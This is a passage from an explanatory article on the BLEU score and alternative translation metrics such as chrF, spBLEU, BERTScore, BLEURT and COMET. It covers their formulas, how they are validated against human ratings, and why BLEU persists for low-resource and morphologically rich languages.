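# BLEU for low-resource languages: why it is still the default score for generated text, and what it misses

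## What BLEU computes and how a metric is tested against human judgement

BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy") is an automatic score for machine-generated text. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM devised it in 2001 for machine translation. Researchers have since used it for other generated text, including data-to-text generation, where a system describes a table or a set of facts in sentences. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences the machine's text shares with a reference, a text a person wrote from the same input.

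A computer can calculate BLEU in seconds for any language that has reference texts, whereas human judges are slow and expensive. Newer metrics built on neural language models usually agree better with those judges, but they cover few of the world's languages. BLEU is still the score researchers report most often for low-resource languages, which have little digital text, few translations and few or no human quality ratings. Its usefulness depends on what it counts and how closely those counts match readers' opinions of the text.

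### Counting shared word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, BLEU calculates precision, the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference. Single words show whether the output has the right vocabulary. Longer sequences also reflect word order, since a scrambled sentence still matches the reference on single words but on few sequences of three or four.

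A plain count of matching n-grams can give a bad output a high score. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat", an output of "the" repeated seven times would have a precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, counting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice, so the precision falls to 2/7. If a sentence has several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

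BLEU then combines the four precisions by their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. Precision on its own would favour very short outputs, because a system could offer only the few words it was sure of, so the formula includes a brevity penalty (BP). With p₁ to p₄ for the clipped precisions, c for the length of the output in words and r for the length of the reference:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

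BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

If the reference is "The children are playing in our houses" and the output ends in "house" instead, six of the seven words match, as do five of the six word pairs, four of the five triples and three of the four four-word sequences. Both sentences have seven words, so the brevity penalty is 1. The product of the four fractions is 3/7, its fourth root is 0.809, and BLEU is about 80.9. If the output had stopped after "in", all its words and sequences would have matched, but the brevity penalty of e^(1 − 7/5) would have lowered the score to 67.0.

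Nothing in this calculation depends on which wrong word the output ends with. "The children are playing in our prisons" also scores 80.9. The position of the error, on the other hand, matters a great deal. Suppose the output has the right ending but "play" in place of "playing":

| Sequence length | Output ending "playing in our house" | Output ending "play in our houses" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6/7 | 6/7 |
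| 2 words | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| 3 words | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 words | 3/4 | 0/4 |
| BLEU | 80.9 | 0 |

Every four-word sequence in the second output includes the wrong word, so the four-word precision is zero, and because BLEU multiplies the precisions, the whole score is zero too. Software usually avoids this by smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small number. The common "exponential" method counts half a match for the first sequence length that has none, which gives the second output a score of 41.1. For a sentence this short, the score depends as much on the smoothing rule as on the translation.

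Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for whole test sets, where the problem mostly disappears. The program divides the total clipped matches across all sentences by the total number of n-grams in the output. It also sums the lengths c and r over all sentences. A corpus BLEU score is therefore not the average of its sentences' scores. If the two outputs in the table made up a test set, the pooled precisions would be 12/14, 9/12, 6/10 and 3/8, and BLEU would be 61.7, while the two separate unsmoothed scores average about 40.

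A tokeniser has to split the text into words and punctuation marks before anything is counted, and different tokenisers give different scores for the same output. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) found that such differences in preprocessing often changed BLEU by more than the gain reported for a new method. To fix this, it introduced sacreBLEU, now the standard tool, which applies its own tokeniser and prints the settings beside the score. Two BLEU scores from different papers are comparable only if those settings and the test set are the same.

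### Characters and word pieces

For BLEU, "house" and "houses" are as different as "house" and "prisons". The metric chrF avoids this by comparing sequences of characters, from one to six characters long. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, defines it as

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Here P is the precision, the share of the output's character n-grams that occur in the reference, averaged over the six lengths. R is the recall, the share of the reference's character n-grams that occur in the output, averaged the same way. The parameter β sets how much more recall counts than precision, and is usually 2. Recall falls when an output leaves something out, so chrF needs no brevity penalty. With spaces removed, the example output's 31 letters are the first 31 of the reference's 32, so precision is 1, recall is about 0.966, and chrF is 97.3.

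The variant chrF++ adds single words and word pairs to the average, which lowers the example's score to 94.1. Popović chose this mixture by comparing scores with human ratings of single sentences, translated into English from six languages and from English into Russian. The average correlation with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.526 for a score based on sequences of up to four words, 0.574 for chrF and 0.585 for chrF++. It was 0.414 for four-word sequences alone, 0.537 for single words and 0.579 for three-character sequences. Popović did not test BLEU itself, but these figures are evidence against giving four-word sequences a quarter of the weight, as BLEU does. The gain from chrF to chrF++ is small by comparison, and for Russian, the only target language in the experiment whose words take many forms, adding single words without the pairs worked slightly better.

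Another fix keeps BLEU's formula but changes the units it compares. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) introduced a test set of 3,001 sentences in 101 languages, and a single metric for all of them called spBLEU. Standard tokenisers suit European languages, and splitting at spaces fails for Burmese or Khmer, which do not put spaces between words. spBLEU therefore computes BLEU on word pieces from a single tokeniser, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 pieces and was trained on text from all the languages, with extra weight for those that had little text. A long or rare word breaks into several pieces, so an output can earn credit for part of it.

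The developers checked spBLEU mainly against BLEU with each language's usual tokeniser. The two metrics ranked models almost identically in French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese (a rank correlation of 0.99 each), but the correlation in Tamil was only 0.41. This comparison doesn't show which metric ranks the Tamil models more accurately. The developers also compared both metrics with human rankings for three target languages. For Pashto, both metrics ranked five systems in exactly the same order as the human ranking. BLEU came closer to the human ranking for Russian, and spBLEU came closer for Chinese. The advantage of spBLEU is therefore mostly convenience, because it applies the same procedure to every language.

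BLEU, spBLEU, chrF and chrF++ are overlap metrics, which count the words or characters that the output shares with a reference and need no training on human ratings. TER, which belongs to the same family, counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. The metrics use different scales. In the sacreBLEU documentation, the same English-to-German output scores 20.8 on BLEU, 52.0 on chrF and 49.0 on chrF++.

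### Metrics built on neural language models

Overlap metrics give no credit for a paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", which has the right meaning but shares only the word "cars" with the reference. Learned metrics are designed to compare meanings using an encoder, a language model pretrained on large amounts of plain text. The encoder turns each piece of a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the surrounding words.

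BERTScore uses the encoder's vectors directly. It encodes the output and the reference separately, then computes the cosine similarity between each output vector and each reference vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way. For each piece of the reference, it takes the highest similarity to any piece of the output, and the average of these values is the recall. Doing the same for each piece of the output gives the precision, and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An optional weighting makes rare words count more. BERTScore is an embedding metric because it relies on an encoder whose pretraining text included the language and needs no human ratings. YiSi, an older metric that appears in many of the same comparisons, works similarly.

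*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trains a metric to predict the rating a person would give. The metric uses BERT, Google's encoder, to condense the reference and the output together into one vector, which a final layer turns into a score. In a warm-up stage, the model trains on about 6.5 million sentence pairs and learns to predict several automatic signals for each, including BLEU and BERTScore. The researchers made these pairs from Wikipedia sentences by masking words and letting BERT fill the gaps, translating sentences into another language and back, or dropping words. In the second stage, the model trains on human ratings to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the rating. A few thousand ratings can be enough. The original BLEURT handled only English. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (Sellam, Pu and colleagues, 2020) skipped the warm-up and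 trained a multilingual encoder on ratings from all available languages at once. The resulting metric could usually score a language that had no ratings, provided that the encoder had been trained on plain text in that language.

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also predicts human scores, but it takes the source sentence as a third input. It passes the source, the output and the reference separately through a multilingual encoder and averages each text's token vectors into one sentence vector. It then computes the element-by-element differences and products between the output's vector and each of the other two, and a small neural network turns these into a score. Training again minimises the squared error against human scores. A second version is trained on pairs of translations to place the one people preferred closer to the source and the reference. Both BLEURT and COMET need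 human ratings for training and an encoder that covers the language. Because COMET expects a source sentence, it fits translation better than data-to-text generation, where the input is a table or a list of facts.

### Testing a metric against human ratings

Researchers test these metrics by having people judge a set of outputs, computing the metric on the same outputs, and measuring how closely the two sets of scores agree. The main venue for this is the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares metrics every year.

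The simplest form of human judgement is direct assessment, in which a rater gives each output a score from 0 to 100. Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023) used it in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* for 13 language pairs, twelve of which involve an African language. At least two bilingual native speakers scored each translation, once for adequacy (whether it preserves the meaning of the source) and once for fluency (whether it reads naturally). On the adequacy scale, 0 meant nonsense and 100 meant perfect meaning, with descriptions also given for 34 and 67. Some raters are stricter than others, so the researchers converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from that rater's average. A translation's final score was the average across its raters.

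In error annotation under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, an annotator marks each error and assigns it a type and a severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. The version Rei and colleagues used gives minor errors a weight of 1, major errors 5 and critical errors 10, adjusts the total for sentence length and subtracts it from 100. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), MQM annotation by experts is now the standard at WMT. It requires trained annotators, whom many languages lack. Wang and colleagues found the full scheme too hard for non-experts, so their raters highlighted errors from a short list and then gave a score from 0 to 100. Translations with more highlighted words tended to get lower adequacy scores, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The researchers had first excluded low scores given without any highlighted errors, which strengthens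 the correlation.

Correlation coefficients summarise the agreement between a metric and the raters. Pearson's coefficient measures how well the two sets of scores fit a straight line. With x for the metric's scores, y for the human scores, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. If a metric gives three outputs 10, 20 and 90 and the raters give them 50, 60 and 70, Spearman is 1 because the order is identical, while Pearson is 0.92 because the metric's scores are unevenly spaced and the raters' are not. Many translation studies instead use Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of all output pairs that the metric puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It also runs from −1 to 1.

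Rei and colleagues compared metrics on translation from English into Kazakh, using a Kendall-style test on WMT data from 2019. BLEU scored 0.363, chrF 0.510, BERTScore 0.540 and the ranking version of COMET 0.693. This means that BLEU agreed with the raters on about 68 percent of the pairs of translations and COMET on about 85 percent. These were the easier pairs, since WMT leaves out those whose human scores lie within 25 points of each other. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found the same ranking for a language without ratings in the metrics' training data. COMET and MetricX, another trained metric, agreed best with the raters, chrF++ did worse, and BLEU was close to chance for translation from Spanish into Esperanto.

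All of these results are at segment level, where each data point is one sentence or a similarly short passage. At system level, each data point is one system's metric score and human score for the entire test set. Random errors on single sentences largely cancel out over the test set, so system-level coefficients tend to be much higher. A metric can therefore be good enough to choose between two systems and still be a poor guide to any particular sentence. The multilingual BLEURT of Sellam, Pu and colleagues scored 0.577 at segment level for English into Gujarati and 0.959 at system level, although the size of the gap means little because the first figure is a Kendall-type coefficient and the second a Pearson one.

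System-level coefficients often rest on very few points. For Turkish into English, Zhang and colleagues had five systems, too few to conclude much from the correlations with human scores, which were 0.791 for the precision half of BERTScore, 0.054 for the recall half and 0.657 for BLEU. One very bad system can also produce a high Pearson coefficient, because almost any metric will place it far below the rest. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* recounts how this led researchers to pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the raters. WMT has used a refined form of it since 2024. But no coefficient can make up for having too few systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) correlated metrics with raters over three systems and warned that its Spearman values could show only rough agreement in rank. Without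 ties, three systems allow just four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and a metric that ranked them at random would have a one-in-six chance of a perfect 1. The African data of Wang and colleagues has only one translation system for each language pair, so within a language metrics can be tested only at the segment level.

Disagreement between raters also limits how closely a metric can correlate with their scores. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, or as the correlation between one rater and the others. Wang and colleagues report correlations of 0.797 for adequacy and 0.748 for fluency, after removing translations whose scores lay more than 34 points apart. If each rater's score is the true quality plus an independent error of the same typical size, even a metric that measured true quality perfectly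 would correlate with a single rater only at the square root of the correlation between raters, which for adequacy is about 0.89. Against the average of two raters, it would reach about 0.94. Less careful rating lowers the limit. If the correlation between raters were 0.4, a perfect metric could reach no more than 0.63 against one rater.

A low coefficient can therefore reflect a poor metric, noisy ratings or both. In Sellam and colleagues' original BLEURT paper, BLEURT had an average Kendall coefficient of 0.625 on the 2017 WMT ratings, and sentence-level BLEU had 0.324. On the 2018 ratings, which the organisers described as noisier, the coefficients were 0.356 and 0.228. BLEURT's coefficient for 2018 was barely higher than BLEU's for 2017, though BLEURT was well ahead in both years. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) addresses this problem by placing each metric on a scale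 between a trivial baseline and the performance of human annotators. Few studies of low-resource languages offer such a scale, and without one a coefficient is best compared with those of other metrics on the same ratings.

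## Why BLEU is still the default where no trained metric exists

### How often researchers use it

The best available count of BLEU's use in low-resource text generation comes from *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (McGiff and Nikolov, 2025), a systematic review of ways to build text generators from little training data. It covers 54 papers, 49 from a search of seven databases and five from reference lists. A single reviewer chose the 49 from 590 unique records, using a program that ranks papers by likely relevance for the first round of screening. BLEU appears in 61 percent of the 54 papers, ROUGE (an overlap metric common in summarisation) in 9 percent, and human evaluation and COMET in three papers each (6 percent).

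The 61 percent figure is probably a little low. Six of the 54 papers report no experiments, and among the other 48 the share is about 69 percent. The review also lists sacreBLEU as a separate metric, although it is a program for computing BLEU. On the other hand, 57 percent of the papers are about translation, the task BLEU was made for, and the most frequent languages include Hindi and Turkish, which have far more digital text than most languages in this position. A second reviewer might also have chosen somewhat different papers, but none of these points changes the order of the metrics.

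BLEU also shapes what researchers believe about their methods. Back-translation, for example, creates extra training data by translating target-language text back into the source language. McGiff and Nikolov cite seven papers in which back-translation helped, and in all seven the evidence is a higher BLEU score.

*A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), since updated with searches run in July 2026, covers 36 papers selected from 17,618 search results. All nine papers in its main table of translation results report BLEU, while three report chrF and two report TER. The BLEU scores run from 0.04 to 0.81 on a scale of 0 to 1, or from about 5 to 81 on the scale used here. For English into Twi alone, they run from 5 to 72.

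Recent work still uses BLEU. WMT's *Low-Resource Indic Language Translation* (2025) was a competition for systems translating between English and seven languages of north-east India, among them Mizo, Khasi and Bodo. The organisers announced automatic scoring with "BLEU, TER etc." alongside evaluation by native speakers. In *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul-English*, Vashai and Maiti (2026) built what they believe are the first translation systems for Tangkhul, a language of Manipur with 150,000 to 200,000 speakers. They compared three models by BLEU and chrF++. An existing model with no Tangkhul training scored 0.03 BLEU, a small model trained on their data scored 12.2, and a larger one that reads raw bytes scored 40.0.

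Missing language coverage does not fully explain the Tangkhul case, because the systems translate into English, which every learned metric covers, and BERTScore compares only the English output and reference. Vashai and Maiti computed BERTScore and COMET only for their best system, so these scores can't be used to compare the three systems. The two trained models are 28 BLEU points apart, so the learned metrics would almost certainly have ranked the same system first, but the choice of metric matters more when systems are close.

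### Reasons that favour chrF just as much

BLEU needs no training or human ratings, so researchers can use it as soon as a language has a test set, but the reference translations cost money. For *AFRIDOC-MT*, Alabi, Azime and colleagues (2025) had health and technology documents translated from English into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yorùbá and Zulu, and paid each translator $1,250 for 2,500 sentences. At that rate, the 1,982 test sentences in one subject area cost about $1,000 per language. Researchers can reuse those references for free with every later system, whereas a human evaluation requires people to rate each new output. Alabi and colleagues could afford human ratings for only three models.

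The computation needed to run a trained metric is a weaker reason to use BLEU. COMET is slow without a graphics processor, but a team that can train a translation model with 1.2 billion parameters, as Vashai and Maiti did, can also score a few thousand sentences with COMET. The larger expense is collecting the human ratings needed to train a metric.

BLEU is also repeatable. The same output, references and settings give the same score on any computer, even years later. A fixed version of COMET is nearly as stable, but its versions differ. Falcão (2023) notes in *COMET for Low-Resource Machine Translation Evaluation* that the first generation of COMET models produced unbounded scores, while the second produces scores between 0 and 1. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate the text, is even less stable if a company can change or withdraw the model.

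All of these advantages apply equally to chrF, which has usually agreed better with human raters. The only argument for BLEU in particular is that it allows comparison with earlier papers, most of which report no other score. The Ghanaian figures show that this comparison is worth little. Issaka and colleagues warn against using their table to compare systems, because the papers differ in test set, BLEU settings, subject matter and the quality of their references.

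A score can mislead even when the test set is known. The Tangkhul test set has 3,856 sentences, but the paper's data split leaves only 3,834 outside the training set. At least 22 test sentences must therefore also be in the training set, and a later system without that overlap would be at a small disadvantage. To compare the systems soundly, researchers must run both on the same sentences or obtain the old system's output. Once they have both outputs, adding chrF takes seconds, so the preference for BLEU is then mostly convention.

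### Which languages the learned metrics cover

The case against learned metrics is stronger because they depend on which languages are in the encoder's pretraining text and, separately, on which languages have human ratings.

The main encoders behind trained metrics each cover about a hundred of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Multilingual BERT, which Sellam and colleagues tried for BLEURT, covers 104. XLM-R, the usual encoder in COMET, covers 100, and mT5, on which MetricX builds, covers 101. All three include Irish and Welsh. Breton is in multilingual BERT and XLM-R, Maltese is only in mT5, and Guarani, Bribri and Nahuatl are in none. Coverage doesn't guarantee quality, because the amount of pretraining text varies enormously between languages. Sellam and colleagues also found that multilingual BERT's vocabulary did not support the scripts of Pashto, Khmer and Inuktitut, so they pretrained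 a larger encoder on the 19 languages that WMT had used in its metric tests.

Human ratings cover far fewer languages. For multilingual BLEURT, Sellam and colleagues had about 506,000 rated sentence pairs in 12 languages, from WMT's 2015 to 2019 evaluations. All the languages were European except Chinese, Gujarati, Kazakh and Turkish. COMET-22, a widely used later version of COMET, was trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2020. Falcão's figures for its 32 language pairs add up to about 938,000 ratings in 18 languages. Translations between English and four languages (Chinese, German, Russian and Czech) account for 68 percent of them. The data includes a few thousand ratings per pair for Tamil, Khmer and Pashto, but none for any African language or indigenous language of the Americas.

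The list of rated language pairs grows slowly. WMT's 2021 and 2022 releases added nine pairs, four of which had at least 10,000 ratings: Ukrainian to English, English to Icelandic, Hausa to English, and English to Hausa.

A trained metric suffers less from having no human ratings in a language than from having an encoder that was never trained on that language. Sellam and colleagues tested multilingual BLEURT on translation from English into Gujarati, Kazakh and Lithuanian before it had been trained on any ratings for those three languages. The table compares it with YiSi, which used multilingual BERT and no human ratings. Both are evaluated on single sentences with WMT's Kendall-type coefficient.

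| Metric | Gujarati | Kazakh | Lithuanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi, multilingual BERT | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| BLEURT, multilingual BERT | 0.550 | 0.529 | 0.516 |
| BLEURT, 19-language encoder | 0.577 | 0.558 | 0.584 |

With the same encoder, training on ratings from other languages improved the metric for Lithuanian, made no difference for Gujarati and made it slightly worse for Kazakh. Switching to the larger encoder, which focused on fewer languages, improved it for all three. A metric can do worse on a language missing from its training data. PRISM, which is built on a multilingual translation model, reached 0.531 for Kazakh and 0.558 for Lithuanian, but only 0.313 for Gujarati, which it was not trained on.

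A trained metric can sometimes work for a language its encoder doesn't cover. Falcão points to the 2020 WMT metrics test, where COMET models reached Pearson correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for English and Inuktitut, although XLM-R, their encoder, wasn't trained on Inuktitut. But a researcher at Microsoft reported unstable results for other uncovered languages, and the company's large published comparison of metrics left such languages out. On some African languages, COMET has agreed with raters less closely than BLEU has. Without human ratings in a language, researchers can't tell in advance whether COMET will work for it.

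Text length also limits trained metrics. XLM-R accepts at most 512 word pieces, and a word often splits into several pieces. The AFRIDOC-MT documents average about 500 to 870 words, depending on the language. Alabi and colleagues used AfriCOMET, the version of COMET for African languages, to check their translators' work sentence by sentence. They sent every sentence that scored below 0.65 back for review and found that many of these translations were not poor. They note that AfriCOMET is a sentence-level tool. For whole documents, they tried another learned metric that accepts long inputs and was trained on ratings for Hausa, Xhosa and Zulu, but it gave nearly identical scores to every model.

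They therefore joined the translated sentences back into documents, computed BLEU and chrF over the whole, and also collected ratings from GPT-4o and from people. GPT-4o's ratings were inconsistent for the African languages. It rated two models' Yorùbá translations 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5 for fluency, higher than it rated most models' English, although Yorùbá had some of the lowest chrF scores. Human ratings agreed much better with chrF. When one model translated health documents into Hausa in blocks of ten sentences instead of one sentence at a time, its chrF fell from 62.5 to 29.0 and its average human rating from 81.5 to 45.7 out of 100. Such a large difference in quality was an easy test for the overlap metrics, but the long-input metric could not separate the models at all.

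### COMET for Maltese and Basque

Falcão studied what it takes to bring a trained metric to a new language, using translation from English into Maltese and from Spanish into Basque. Words in both languages change form a great deal and their order is fairly free, so BLEU's exact matching suits them poorly. COMET-22 had no ratings for either language. XLM-R doesn't cover Maltese, but its published list includes Basque, although Falcão describes Basque as missing too. Basque therefore tests the case where only ratings are missing, while Maltese tests the case where XLM-R coverage is missing as well.

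No ratings existed, so Falcão ran a public campaign to collect them. Volunteers registered on Appraise, a website for rating translations, and gave each machine translation a direct-assessment score. Some items were quality controls that helped identify careless raters. Falcão converted the remaining scores to z-scores and compared them with the output of COMET-22 as released. Falcão then fine-tuned COMET-22 on the new ratings and trained new models from scratch. In other variations, Falcão changed the encoder, rescaled the ratings, or sampled them so that low and high scores were more evenly represented.

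Fine-tuning improved agreement with the raters, but the models were highly sensitive to the distribution of scores in their training data. When most ratings are alike, a model can achieve a low squared error without learning to distinguish good translations from bad ones. Suppose nine translations in ten have a rating of 0.9 and the tenth has 0.3. A model that gives every translation 0.84 has a root-mean-square error of only 0.18. Hundreds of thousands of ratings from many systems include enough bad translations to learn from, but a small set of ratings from a few good systems may include hardly any.

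In *Neural metrics for machine translation quality evaluation awaiting Basque*, Aranberri concludes from the Basque ratings that COMET could probably reach a useful standard for the language, given enough data. That seems right for Basque, which the encoder already covers. It is less certain for Maltese, because a few thousand ratings can train a model to score translations as people do but can't replace the large amount of plain text an encoder needs to learn a language.

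### Ratings from a language model

Where human ratings are too expensive, a language model might supply them. Mohtashami, Verzetti and Rubenstein (2023), in *Learning Translation Quality Evaluation on Low Resource Languages from Large Language Models*, tried this with PaLM, then Google's largest language model. They took sentences from web text in each language and asked PaLM for a second version of each. In one prompt they asked it to keep the meaning without using any of the original words, and in another to change a few words so that the meaning changed a lot. PaLM then rated how similar the two sentences were, from 0 to 4. The researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability PaLM gave to each, to get a continuous score.

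They added these pairs to the human ratings used to train BLEURT, then used the combined data to train a metric based on mT5. They tested it on 1,000 to 2,000 translations from English per language, each scored by one human rater. The table gives sentence-level Pearson correlations with those scores. The last column is for the largest experiment, which used synthetic ratings in all nine languages.

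| Language | BLEU | Metric trained on human ratings | With PaLM's ratings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.035 | 0.273 | 0.300 |
| Urdu | 0.069 | 0.261 | 0.279 |
| Mongolian | 0.025 | 0.142 | 0.156 |
| Punjabi | 0.080 | 0.184 | 0.194 |
| Arabic | 0.061 | 0.229 | 0.236 |
| Persian | 0.150 | 0.418 | 0.425 |
| Macedonian | 0.159 | 0.265 | 0.266 |
| Spanish | 0.130 | 0.321 | 0.315 |
| Belarusian | 0.051 | 0.214 | 0.199 |

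The synthetic ratings helped slightly in most languages and hurt in two, for an average gain of 0.007. Mohtashami and colleagues suggest that the losses come from errors in PaLM's ratings, or from differences between its rewritten sentences and real machine translations. PaLM's rewrites were usually grammatical, so they gave the metric few examples of the broken grammar that weak translation systems produce.

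The step from the first column to the second is much larger. The metric trained on the WMT ratings in BLEURT's data beat sentence-level BLEU in all nine languages, although none of them is among the twelve those ratings cover. The encoder's training data included plain text in all nine, and the training on ratings in other languages carried over. The lack of ratings is therefore a poor reason to report only BLEU for a language that an encoder covers. However, none of the metrics is a good guide to single sentences here. Even the best result, 0.425 for Persian, is weak, although having one rater per translation lowers all the figures.

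PaLM could also rate the translations directly. Its ratings had Spearman correlations with the human scores of 0.163 for Arabic, 0.262 for Urdu and 0.105 for Mongolian, close to the trained metric's and well above BLEU's. Mohtashami and colleagues trained a small metric instead because querying PaLM for every translation was slow and expensive.

### The evidence behind BLEU's reputation

BLEU became the standard because of a small experiment. *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Papineni et al., 2002) scored five sets of translations from Chinese into English, three by commercial programs and two by people. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated a sample of the sentences from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

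These coefficients were calculated from only five data points. The programs had BLEU scores of about 5, 8 and 9, and the human translators 19 and 26. The large gap between the two groups almost guarantees a high Pearson coefficient. BLEU also ranked the three programs in the same order as the raters did, but this is weak evidence with so few systems. The experiment showed that BLEU could detect large differences in the quality of translations into English, a language with few word endings.

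*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) argues that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. One reason the paper gives is that an output usually matches the reference in separate chunks, and BLEU cannot check their order. If an output consists of ten chunks with no matching word pair across their boundaries, the chunks can be arranged in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways. Every arrangement scores at least as high as the original, though most would be nonsense.

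Callison-Burch and colleagues found cases where BLEU disagreed with human judges. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation by the US standards institute NIST, the entry that the judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. People had edited that entry's output, so its wording was unlike that of the automatic systems. BLEU also underrated Systran, a program based on hand-written rules, relative to statistical systems. They concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing very different ones. This matters for low-resource languages, where a rule-based system may be the main alternative to a neural one.

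Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. The evidence supported using BLEU as a diagnostic tool, which lets developers quickly check whether a translation system is improving. It did not support using BLEU to evaluate single texts, to test scientific hypotheses, or to evaluate generated text other than translation. A translation has to follow its source closely, so two good translations tend to share many words. Two good descriptions of the same table may share fewer, because they can start from different facts, leave some out or join them differently. Researchers still use BLEU for tasks other than translation. McGiff and Nikolov's review includes one paper that used it to evaluate dialogue generation and another that used it to evaluate the generation of questions and answers in Tibetan.

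Two years later, even the evidence for using BLEU to compare translation systems weakened. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) recalculated metrics' correlations with human ratings in WMT's 2019 data after removing outliers, systems far better or worse than the others. For several language pairs, BLEU's high correlation dropped sharply without them. They also found that small BLEU differences often did not match any difference that human raters could confirm. They recommended that researchers replace BLEU and TER as their main metrics with chrF or one of two learned metrics, YiSi and ESIM. Of these three, only chrF can be used for a language that no encoder covers.

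## How word endings, long words and spelling lower the score

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on translations into English, where most words have only a few forms. Turkish expresses with suffixes much of what English expresses with separate words. The English reference from the earlier example, "The children are playing in our houses", has seven words, and its Turkish counterpart has three:

*Çocuklar evlerimizde oynuyor*

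In Turkish, *çocuk-lar* ("children") is "child" with a plural ending. *Ev-ler-imiz-de* ("in our houses") is "house" with endings for the plural, "our" and "in", and *oynu-yor* ("is playing") is "play" with the present continuous ending. If a system leaves *-ler* out of *evlerimizde*, it produces *evimizde* ("in our house"), the same mistake as writing "house" for "houses" in English.

### One wrong ending

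The English output with this mistake matched six of its seven words and most of its longer sequences, and scored 80.9. The Turkish output matched two of its three words, but the wrong word is in both word pairs and the only three-word sequence, so BLEU without smoothing is 0.

Sentence length also contributes to that zero. A three-word sentence contains no four-word sequence, so the plain formula gives 0 even to an exact copy of the reference. Software can avoid this by ignoring word sequences longer than the sentence. Exponential smoothing then counts half a match for the pairs and a quarter of a match for the triple. With both settings, the score is the cube root of 2/3 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 34.7 on a 100-point scale. The table adds three more outputs that also score 0 without smoothing.

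| Output | Meaning | Smoothed BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Çocuklar evimizde oynuyor* | The children are playing in our house | 34.7 | 77.9 |
| *Çocuklar evlerimizde oynuyorlar* | The children are playing in our houses | 55.0 | 97.5 |
| *Çocuklar evlerimizde oynamıyor* | The children are not playing in our houses | 55.0 | 85.4 |
| *Çocuklar oynuyor evlerimizde* | The children are playing in our houses | 39.7 | 81.2 |

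The second output is correct, because Turkish allows but does not require a plural ending on the verb when the subject is plural. The third output has the opposite meaning, but BLEU gives both the same score. chrF scores the second much higher.

*On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes the same problem in a real system. Its French output had *êtes*, the plural or polite form of "are", where the reference had the informal *tu es*. The form was arguably correct, but the output got the same BLEU score as an incorrect translation from the baseline system.

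BLEU scores of zero are common for languages with complex word forms. *UTER* (Ouzerrout, 2025) compared several metrics on 89,920 human-rated translations for eight such languages, including Finnish, Estonian, Kazakh and Xhosa. The median human rating was 54 out of 100, while the median BLEU score was 0.

Pooling the counts over a test set removes the zeros but not the bias. Suppose each word of an output has the same chance q of differing from the reference, whatever its neighbours do. A sequence of n words then matches with probability (1 − q)^n, and the geometric mean of the four precisions is

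BLEU ≈ 100 × (1 − q)^2.5

because 2.5 is the average of one, two, three and four. One wrong word in every three sentences like the example is one word in 21 in English but one in nine in Turkish. BLEU would be about 88.5 for the English and 74.5 for the Turkish, with the same number of mistakes. Most Turkish text is less compressed than this sentence, so the usual gap would be smaller.

BLEU counts permitted variants as errors, which can lower one Turkish system's score more than another's. The ranking of the two systems therefore depends partly on which one happens to use the same forms as the reference. A large test set averages out some of this luck, but it cannot correct for a system that consistently uses *oynuyorlar* where the reference translator preferred *oynuyor*.

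### Comparing scores across languages

Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020) argue in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* that BLEU can't show whether translations into one language are worse than translations into another, because languages use different numbers of words for the same meaning. By their argument, a score of 38 into English and 30 into Finnish would not show that the Finnish translations are worse. Their example is "I will have been programming", which is five words in English and could be one word in a language with enough verb endings. A system translating into English can earn partial credit for getting four of the five words right, but a system producing the single word gets no credit unless the whole word is correct.

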